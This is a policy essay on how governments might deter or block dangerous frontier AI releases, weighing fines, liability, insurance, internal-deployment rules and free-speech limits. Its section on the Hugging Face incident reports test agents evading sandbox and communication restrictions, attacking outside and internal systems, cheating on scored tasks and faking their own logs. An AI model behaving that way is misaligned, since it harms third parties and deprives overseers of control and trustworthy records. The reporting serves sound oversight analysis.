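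Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, became more critical of Anthropic over the autumn. In October he called its draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, although weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By 30 November he was praising Amodei's essay but accusing Anthropic of wanting to build self-improving AI "with as little oversight from democratically accountable bodies as possible". He pointed out that the only federal bill the company had supported contained none of the measures in the essay. He guessed that Anthropic would call the draft a mistake, an explanation he found implausible.

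Bullock's criticism of the gap between the essay and the bill is fair, but the evidence does not fully support his conclusion about motives. A company that wanted no oversight would be unlikely to have its chief executive ask for a power to block its own training runs, unless it expected Congress never to grant that power. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of the outline as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone else write the strong bill the essay describes, after which Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supports it.

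## Fines and liability as an alternative to blocking

A government can also leave the release decision to the developer and make a bad decision expensive. A company that cares only about money will then hold back a dangerous model when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authorities catch and penalise the company, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by releasing the model now and not later. If releasing early is worth $100 million and the authorities penalise one bad release in four, the penalty has to exceed $400 million.

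### What four weeks are worth

Suppose a developer has finished a model but needs four more weeks to fix its filters. The revenue it would defer by waiting roughly indicates G. Anthropic told US securities regulators that its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The figure is unaudited, and the filing also warns of slower growth, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

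Anthropic takes in $81 billion a year, or about $6.2 billion every four weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI's annual run rate near $50 billion, or $3.8 billion every four weeks. Axios had reported an OpenAI run rate near $70 billion in September, or $5.4 billion every four weeks.

Deferred revenue only approximates G, and these totals are usually far too high because the company keeps selling its older models while it waits. If the new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, a four-week wait defers about $620 million. Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS, so about $255 million would remain after computing costs. But a customer who switches to a rival during the wait may never come back. A working figure of $620 million is reasonable, though the true value could easily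 be half or double that.

### The maximum fines

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same two amounts for Illinois's SB 315. The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act's rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

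| Law | Maximum fine for Anthropic | Time Anthropic needs to earn it | Chance of a penalty needed if G is $620 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 6 minutes | Even certainty isn't enough |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | 6 minutes, then 19 minutes | Even certainty isn't enough |
| EU, if it decides in 2026 | $138 million | 15 hours | Even certainty isn't enough |
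| EU, if it decides in 2027 | At least $1 billion | At least 4.5 days | 62% or less |

The EU's cap on fines is based on revenue in the "preceding" year, so it lags behind what a fast-growing company currently earns. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.59 billion for 2025 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law, Anthropic's maximum fine will rise more than sevenfold on 1 January 2027, even before the last three months of 2026 are counted.

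The state fines are hundreds of times too small. A state could allege several violations, but it would have to prove more than 620 at $1 million each. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a release that breaks the developer's framework is one violation or a new one each day. New York and Illinois also charge $1,000 a day for a missing registration statement, but Anthropic earns that much in less than half a second. If a developer's framework permits a dangerous release, the release isn't a violation, so the size of the fine doesn't matter.

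Legislators had considered larger sums. The California State Assembly records that SB 53's maximum was once $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million. Even $30 million is less than 5% of the $620 million. SB 1047 came closer because it tied the fine to the cost of training computation and capped it at 30% for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That would be $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul acknowledged at the signing of his state's law that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough".

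A small fine can still have some effect, because a company publicly found to have broken its own safety rules could lose customers and government contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI also both held back models in 2026 without facing a fine for releasing them. But in these cases the restraint comes from the company's concern for its reputation or from its own caution, both of which existed before the law.

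### Fines that grow with revenue, and prison

Anthropic proposed in its June framework that fines should rise with repeated violations and scale with a company's global revenue. It didn't suggest a percentage, but the deterrence condition gives one. If a model adds 10% to a company's revenue, releasing it four weeks early (7.7% of a year) gains the company about 0.77% of a year's revenue. To deter this, the fine must exceed 1.5% of annual revenue if the chance of a penalty is 50%, or 7.7% if the chance is 10%. These percentages are the same for a company of any size, which is the main advantage over a fixed sum. The EU's 3% would fall within this range if the Commission applied it to current revenue.

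Large fines can also deter safe releases if the authorities make mistakes. Suppose the fine is $2 billion, and the authorities penalise half of dangerous releases and 5% of safe ones. The average fine is then $1 billion for a dangerous release and $100 million for a safe one, so a developer that would gain $620 million from releasing either model holds back only the dangerous one. If they penalise 40% of safe releases instead, the average fine for a safe release rises to $800 million, and the developer holds back both models.

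The threat of prison falls on executives personally. An early version of SB 1047 required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but its sponsor replaced this with civil penalties in August 2024. US export-control law already allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties in June, the company switched off two models within hours, though it had other reasons to obey the government.

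Criminal law works best against lies and defiance of a clear order. It works poorly against bad judgments about risk, because prosecutors must usually prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. An executive who sincerely believed that a model added a 0.1% risk would probably be acquitted even if the true figure was 1%. The threat of prosecution might also make employees reluctant to write down their doubts.

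### Paying for the harm

Civil liability makes the developer compensate people its model has injured. Victims usually have to show that the developer's carelessness caused their injury, but if strict liability applies, they only have to show that the model caused it. The new state laws preserve such claims. SB 53 states that its duties do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", and the Illinois General Assembly used the same words.

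Liability has the advantage that nobody has to choose F in advance, because the payment matches the harm. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and four more weeks of work would cut this to 0.1%. Waiting would cost the developer $620 million but reduce the expected loss by $9 billion, so a developer that had to pay for the whole catastrophe would wait.

But no developer could pay $1 trillion. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes this weakness. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it treats any larger harm as equal to its assets. If the developer in the example could pay at most $50 billion, waiting would reduce its expected payment by only $450 million (0.9% of $50 billion). That is less than $620 million, so it would release the model. The other $950 billion of harm would fall on the victims. The incentive to wait is therefore weakest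 for the largest harms, which are the main reason for wanting a deployment gate.

Anthropic's market value doesn't solve this, because it mostly reflects hopes of future profit, which would collapse if the company's model had just caused a catastrophe. The value can also drop sharply without any disaster. Before Anthropic went public, some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. Victims might also have to share what was left with suppliers, since Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. Its shareholders would lose their investment but wouldn't owe the victims anything more.

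Smaller developers have the same problem at a much lower level of harm. A start-up with $200 million in assets has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion accident than a $1 billion one. The state laws' fines for breaking a framework also don't apply to smaller developers, which are the least able to pay damages.

Causation is also hard to prove. Suppose an attacker used two companies' models and a textbook to make a pathogen. Each company can argue that the attack would have happened without its model, and that the criminal is responsible anyway. If the attacker ran a model with open weights on a private computer, there may be no record of its answers. Strict liability doesn't remove these obstacles. If victims could prove their case only one time in five, the developer's expected payment would fall by another 80%.

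### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against harms they can't pay for. Developers would then pay for the risk through premiums, before any accident. In the example, suppose the law requires $100 billion of cover and the insurer charges the expected loss. The premium is $1 billion a year at a 1% annual risk, but only $100 million at 0.1%. Waiting four weeks cuts the premium by $900 million, more than the $620 million the delay costs, so the developer waits.

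This works only if the insurer can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Expert estimates of cyber risk have differed by more than a factor of ten, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate from. An insurer that can't tell the two apart might charge $1 billion either way, so the developer would gain nothing by improving its filters. Shavell warned that insurance can even reduce care when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are, because the insurer pays for accidents.

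Insurers may also refuse to provide the cover. A car insurer can cover a million drivers because they don't all crash on the same day, but a flaw in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. Insurers also have limited assets, so a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them too. The US nuclear industry is an example of how much insurance might cover. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance, and reactor operators jointly cover further claims up to a total of about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total and leaves any further compensation to Congress.

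Even with $100 billion of insurance, a developer may have too little financial reason to reduce risk. Suppose another $200 million of safety work would cut the risk of causing $1 trillion in harm from 0.1% to 0.01%. The work would avoid $900 million of expected harm but lower the premium by only $90 million, so the developer wouldn't do it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for the uninsurable part of the risk before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, the court would add punitive damages (payment beyond what compensates the victim) that reflect the risk the developer took. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

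After the four-week fix, the model in the example has a 0.1% chance of causing $900 billion of uninsured harm, an expected loss of $900 million. Suppose a minor incident that reveals the same weakness is 100 times as likely, at 10%. If the court awards $9 billion for that incident, which a large developer could pay, the developer's expected payment is also $900 million. If the extra $200 million of work also makes the minor incident ten times less likely, it saves the developer $810 million in expected damages, so the developer does the work.

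OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would be a natural test case. It had an identifiable victim, and investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents did, so causation is easier to prove than after a mass poisoning. But the court would also have to estimate how likely a much worse outcome had been, and uncertainty about that probability also makes insurance difficult.

The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the minor incident did $10 million of damage, a court following that guidance would award less than $100 million, far below the $9 billion the calculation requires.

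Some dangers may also give no warning, because a terrorist's first successful use of a model to make a pathogen could be the catastrophe. When warnings occur, a developer facing a $9 billion award has a strong reason to hide them. California's penalty for failing to report an incident is at most $1 million, so a legislature that adopted Weil's proposal would also need to raise that penalty.

### Fines compared with a blocking order

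Before blocking a model, an agency must judge whether the risk is closer to 1% or 0.1%. A court awarding ordinary damages only has to determine what happened and who was responsible. Liability also leaves the release decision with the developer, which usually knows its model best. A developer that is rightly confident can release a useful model without first convincing a cautious official.

Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), argues that liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks, and when running a regulator is expensive, since courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, so the choice depends mostly on the size of the harm. A company with Anthropic's revenue could pay for $1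 billion of property damage, the figure at which Anthropic's October draft would allow a block. It couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, and no payment could reverse deaths or recall published weights.

Fines and blocking orders can strengthen each other, because a fine adds to the cost of a bad release and a blocking order reduces the gain. In the example, the new model earns about $22 million a day, so a developer that released it four weeks early but had to withdraw it after five days would gain $111 million instead of $620 million. The EU's maximum fine of $138 million for 2026 was too small to deter the larger gain, but it would deter the smaller one if the chance of a penalty exceeded 80%. Gluck lists both court injunctions and fines as remedies under New York's law, so the state may be able to combine them when a developer breaks its own framework.

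Blocking orders need penalties to enforce them. A company that ignored a Commission request to withdraw the model could earn back the 2026 maximum fine in just over six days. A fine for each day of noncompliance that exceeded the model's daily revenue would remove the incentive to ignore the request.

Liability also remains useful after a regulator has allowed a release. If approval protected developers from lawsuits, they would have less financial reason to fix dangerous flaws they discovered later. Anthropic's June framework therefore recommends that compliance with a federal law give developers no immunity from state liability claims.

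## What a release block misses, and how it could be misused

A power to block releases does nothing about a model its developer never plans to release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, so a government would have had no planned release to block.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

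The agents were copies of OpenAI's models that worked on computer tasks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training runs in May and June. For many training tasks, OpenAI had given the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know agents had been communicating. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed its cybersecurity tests.

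In these tests, each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board that one of them had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

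METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They could already work out the codes, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Some recognised that attacking another company was outside their task and did it anyway. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. From 13 to 19 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

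Requiring approval before release wouldn't have helped with GPT-5.6 Sol either, the model that played a smaller part in the attack. OpenAI had made it available to everyone on 9 July, but the copies in the tests ran with weaker safeguards than the public version. Approval of the public version would have revealed little about how safely OpenAI was using the model internally.

OpenAI tests a model's hacking skill partly to decide what safeguards the model needs before release. For these tests, testers have to turn off the filters that normally restrict the model. A law requiring more demanding tests before release would therefore lead developers to run more models without these filters, so it would also need to set standards for isolating them.

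Other companies also use models internally that they don't plan to sell. In August, Anthropic disclosed one that it calls Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the same disclosure, Anthropic said that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its biological-weapons filters were off.

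### Rules for models that stay inside the company

Internal models can be more dangerous than public ones because companies often give them fewer safeguards and more access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an internal research model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot normally can't do. Outsiders also see less of an internal model, since it has no outside users to complain and no independent researchers testing it.

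| Law or proposal | Does it cover internal use? | What could an authority do? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Yes, if the use is "extensive" | Penalise a developer that breaks its own framework |
| EU AI Act | Probably, but its reach before a model is on the market is disputed | Request safeguards or restrictions |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025 | Only partly | Demand information, but enforce only after release |
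| Anthropic's June framework | Unclear | Restrict models already deployed |
| Anthropic's October draft | Yes | Ask a judge to suspend the use if the danger is imminent |
| Amodei's November outline | Yes | Block the use directly |

California's law requires a developer's framework to address the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But legislators didn't define "extensively", the word that determines when internal use calls for a review of the safeguards. A company could argue that a two-week test by one team isn't extensive, even if it involves thousands of agents.

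Anthropic's June framework is unclear about whether it covers internal use. It defines catastrophic risk to include a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which suggests that internal use counts, but the agency's main ground for acting concerns models "as deployed". Thomas Woodside, who works on AI policy, has criticised this ambiguity.

Even a law that covers internal use may exempt tests. New York's original ban on unreasonably risky models didn't apply when a developer was evaluating a model, so it probably wouldn't have covered the July tests. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed his bill would have covered the incident.

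Whether current California law required OpenAI to report the attack depends largely on whether the agents deceived the company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) noted that public reports didn't reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. In August, METR published evidence that they had. Agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained some faked entries, all on a small scale.

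But the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack did limited damage. The law also excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI had designed its tests to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

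Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected capabilities and security failures even if nobody is hurt, and to report on their most capable unreleased models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly asked California for stricter rules about a month after disclosing its role in the attack. The company wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

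Reporting is less burdensome than a block, but it can discourage testing. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it can reduce its legal exposure by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena propose setting a minimum standard for the assessments. The reports are also of limited use if they stay with a state agency that can't act on them, and some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use.

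A regulator could prevent a dangerous test only if it had authority before the test began. Kwon and Casper compare AI companies with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. An AI regulator couldn't require proof of safety before anyone runs a model, because the developer has to run it to find out whether it is safe. The regulator could instead approve use in stages, starting with an isolated test, then a small team, then the whole company. Each stage would delay research, including research on safety, and companies would have a reason to label ordinary work as testing.

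### Open weights and foreign developers

Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator would have to review them before publication. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers for a few months while the regulator watched how people used it. But the regulator would be watching a model with filters, which attackers would remove as soon as they had the weights. The delay would also hold back researchers and small companies that need the weights to study or adapt the model.

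Foreign developers are harder to control. The Center for American Progress counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among frontier developers. A US agency could stop American cloud companies from offering a Chinese model, but it couldn't stop the developer from publishing the weights in China or a criminal from downloading them.

Since 2023, China has required public-facing AI services to pass a security assessment and register before they launch (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). But regulators there also judge whether a model conforms to "core socialist values", so an American official can't tell from their approval whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen.

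A block on an American model may only buy time. OpenAI predicted in August that many other models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown in July. If a foreign open model matches a blocked American one after nine months, a six-month block keeps the ability from attackers for its full length, but a two-year block does so only for the first nine months. For the remaining fifteen, it mostly hurts the developer and its lawful customers.

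Nine months could still be valuable if defenders use them well. Hospitals could install software fixes, and laboratories could improve their screening of orders for dangerous genetic material. These defences work against any model, whoever released it. But they need public money, some take years, and a hospital with old equipment may never install the fixes.

### Updates and new tools

A model's risk can change after a regulator has approved it. Suppose a model starts with a 0.1% annual risk under a 0.2% limit, and each monthly update raises the risk by a tenth. After eight updates the risk is 0.21%, which is over the limit. If a rule required a new review only when a single update raised the risk by at least a fifth, none of these updates would trigger one.

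Current rules largely let developers decide when a changed model needs a new assessment or updated disclosures. Kwon and Casper note that under Europe's Code of Practice, developers reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the developers themselves decide what counts as material. California and New York don't specify which changes require a developer to update its disclosures between regular reports.

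The regulator could compare each update with the version it last approved, so that it counts small increases together. The developer would then have to repeat the main tests for every update, and an urgent security fix might have to wait for the results. The law could exempt changes that only strengthen safeguards. But a change that makes a model refuse more biology questions might also make it worse at following instructions, so someone would have to check whether the exemption applied.

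New tools can matter more than changes to the model itself. A chatbot that can explain a software flaw becomes more dangerous once it can run code and use the internet. The number of agents working together also matters. METR found that the agents in July together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, which a test of one agent would have missed. They managed this partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

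An approval could specify which tools a model may use and how many copies may work together. The developer would then need permission for each addition, even one as harmless as a calendar. Requiring permission only for listed high-risk additions, such as unsupervised internet access, would be less burdensome, but the list would go out of date.

### Who would do the reviews?

As already described, Anthropic announced new models at least five times between February and early November 2026, and OpenAI at least three times. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers. If all five matched the average pace of those two, an agency such as CAISI would receive at least two models a month, not counting updates and internal models.

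METR's investigation gives some idea of what one careful review might require. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyze around 1,300 extremely long transcripts. At that cost, reviewing two models a month would take just under $10 million of computing a year, roughly Anthropic's revenue every hour. A release review is a different job and could cost much more, but computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle.

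Time and access are harder to provide. OpenAI originally invited the researchers for two days. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, told The Indian Express that they learned about the complex way the agents had organized themselves only on their last day, in mid-August (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). If OpenAI hadn't invited them back, they would have missed it.

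The researchers also had too much material to read, so they relied on AI models to analyze it. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said these models were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. This is a problem for any plan to use AI to make up for a shortage of human reviewers, especially if the model under review is trying to deceive its reviewers.

OpenAI also decided what METR could investigate. The attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July was out of scope. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, where one of the investigators works, thinks that attack was probably more important than the one on Hugging Face. METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges considering whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An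 evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

Under OpenAI's proposed federal law, which Khan analyzes, a release could go ahead if CAISI's evaluation ran late, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. Khan notes that reviewers also lack agreed ways to measure two of the dangers the proposal covers, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Extra staff wouldn't solve that immediately, because someone has to develop the methods first.

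Private evaluators could add capacity, but Khan points out that the country would have to build that industry from scratch. With only about five developers to assess, a government team might be faster to set up and more independent. It would need specialists whom the companies also want to hire, and some of its work would require security clearances. The European unit that uses the Commission's powers has had to start with 36 people.

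An agency could save its scarce experts' time by reviewing only models that are much more capable than any it has already seen, but a developer could then avoid review by releasing a large improvement in several small steps. Khan also warns Congress against cancelling state laws before the federal system works, because that would leave a period with neither.

### Trading approval for favours

An agency that can delay a release has leverage over the developer. By the earlier estimate, a four-week delay to a new model would cost Anthropic about $620 million. The company would save money by giving in to any demand that cost less, even one unrelated to safety.

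Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials would start with reasonable conditions and add political ones. An administration might first ask for proof that a model won't help build a cyber weapon, and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel offers China as a warning. Its registry began as a light requirement that applied after launch, but regulators gradually turned it into a licensing system by withholding approval. The comparison is limited because American companies can sue their government before independent judges, though a lawsuit is little help to a company that can't delay its launch.

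The Center for American Progress, on the political left, has similar fears. It imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect them because the administration hasn't published the rules of its voluntary review.

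The best evidence that an administration might misuse a release block is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company sued in March 2026 after the government labelled it a national security threat, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*. President Trump also directed federal agencies to stop using its products. Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to change its model and drop its guidelines. The administration was still fighting over the label in federal court after the June export order, according to the Center for American Progress.

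If Berry is right, officials were willing to use a security power against a company because of a policy disagreement. But the Pentagon wasn't deciding whether a model was safe to release, and a government can legitimately refuse to buy a product that doesn't suit it. The June order against Fable 5 is weaker evidence of retaliation because Amazon's researchers had found a real flaw in the model. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have issued it.

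Loesel would keep reviews voluntary to avoid the danger. But Commerce issued the June order without any law on AI releases, and OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Londono (2026) writes in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's existing power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits". Without a new law, that power would stay as it is. A new law could restrict it, but only if Congress also prevented officials from using export controls to bypass the new procedure.

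Amodei wants a blocking power with built-in protections against misuse, and four are common in the proposals:

- Fixed grounds would stop an agency from blocking a model over its political answers, because only listed dangers would count.
- Equal treatment would be hard to enforce unless the blocked company could see evidence about its competitors' models, which the court might have to keep confidential.
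- Published reasons would let outsiders compare decisions. The agency would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, and it could abuse that exception.
- Fast court review would reduce the government's leverage. If a court ruled in one week instead of four, the delay would cost Anthropic about $155 million instead of $620 million.

These safeguards work best against a formal order. They do much less about a phone call in which an official hints that a review would go faster if the company changed its model. The company may prefer to agree quietly, which leaves no order for a judge to examine. Congress could require officials to put every request for a delay in writing and disclose it to a congressional committee. Letting a release go ahead when the agency misses its deadline would also keep officials from gaining by stalling, but this rule reduces safety more when the agency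 has less capacity to review models.

### Would a block violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts presume that a *prior restraint*, a ban on expression before it happens, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication threatened national security. A blocking order could face the same presumption if releasing a model counts as expression.

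*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) gives two reasons why a model's output is protected. The first is that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, so it doesn't matter that a model isn't a person. The second comes from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies select posts. Barthold argues that an AI company makes similar editorial choices when it selects training data and decides what its model should refuse.

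Courts have not clearly accepted either step. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the protection would extend to choices that a company hands over to an AI tool. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, proceed. The judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, but left the question open for later in the case.

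The Supreme Court's January 2025 decision on TikTok suggests that a block could survive even if the First Amendment applies. Congress had required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or shut it down in the United States. According to the Civitas Institute, TikTok's main argument was that its recommendation algorithm is protected speech. The institute counters that an algorithm is "not self-evidently speech". The Court assumed without deciding that the law affected protected expression, and unanimously upheld the law. It applied a less demanding test because one of the government's main aims, keeping Americans' data from China, was unrelated to what anyone said on the app.

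A law aimed at models that can hack hospitals could rely on similar reasoning, since it targets the hacking. A law against "harmful" answers would be harder to defend. xAI has sued Colorado, arguing that the state's AI law would silence speech the state disagrees with, according to the Cato Institute. Limiting a blocking law to fixed grounds based on physical harm would therefore protect the law in court and shield companies from political demands.

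The free-speech objection is probably weakest for internal use, where the public receives nothing. It is stronger for a public chatbot, and perhaps strongest for open weights, because putting a file online for anyone to study looks most like publishing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, which programmers use to exchange ideas. Weights are a less obvious case, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of anything. If courts extended the protection to weights, the government would face its heaviest legal burden when blocking open weights, the one kind of release it has to stop in advance. Research papers are plainly protected, so an order that also stopped a developer from publishing its methods would be much more likely to be struck down.

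Procedure could decide whether a release block survives in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go promptly to court and carry the burden of proof. If judges treated models like films, Anthropic's October draft would fit these rules fairly well because the government must persuade a judge before it can block anything, whereas a licensing system with no deadline would fit them badly. The draft also requires an "imminent" danger, which makes it too narrow for slow-building biological risks but might help it in court, because judges have required an immediate threat before allowing a prior restraint.

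A company can also challenge a block that punishes it for its opinions, even if no court ever treats a model's output as speech. Anthropic's complaint against the administration, quoted by Reason (2026), relies on the company's right to express its views about AI safety and the limits of its models. It would be difficult to prove why an official acted. A regulator who resented a company's criticism could still point to a real weakness in its model, and a judge would have to decide whether the regulator would have blocked the model for that weakness anyway.
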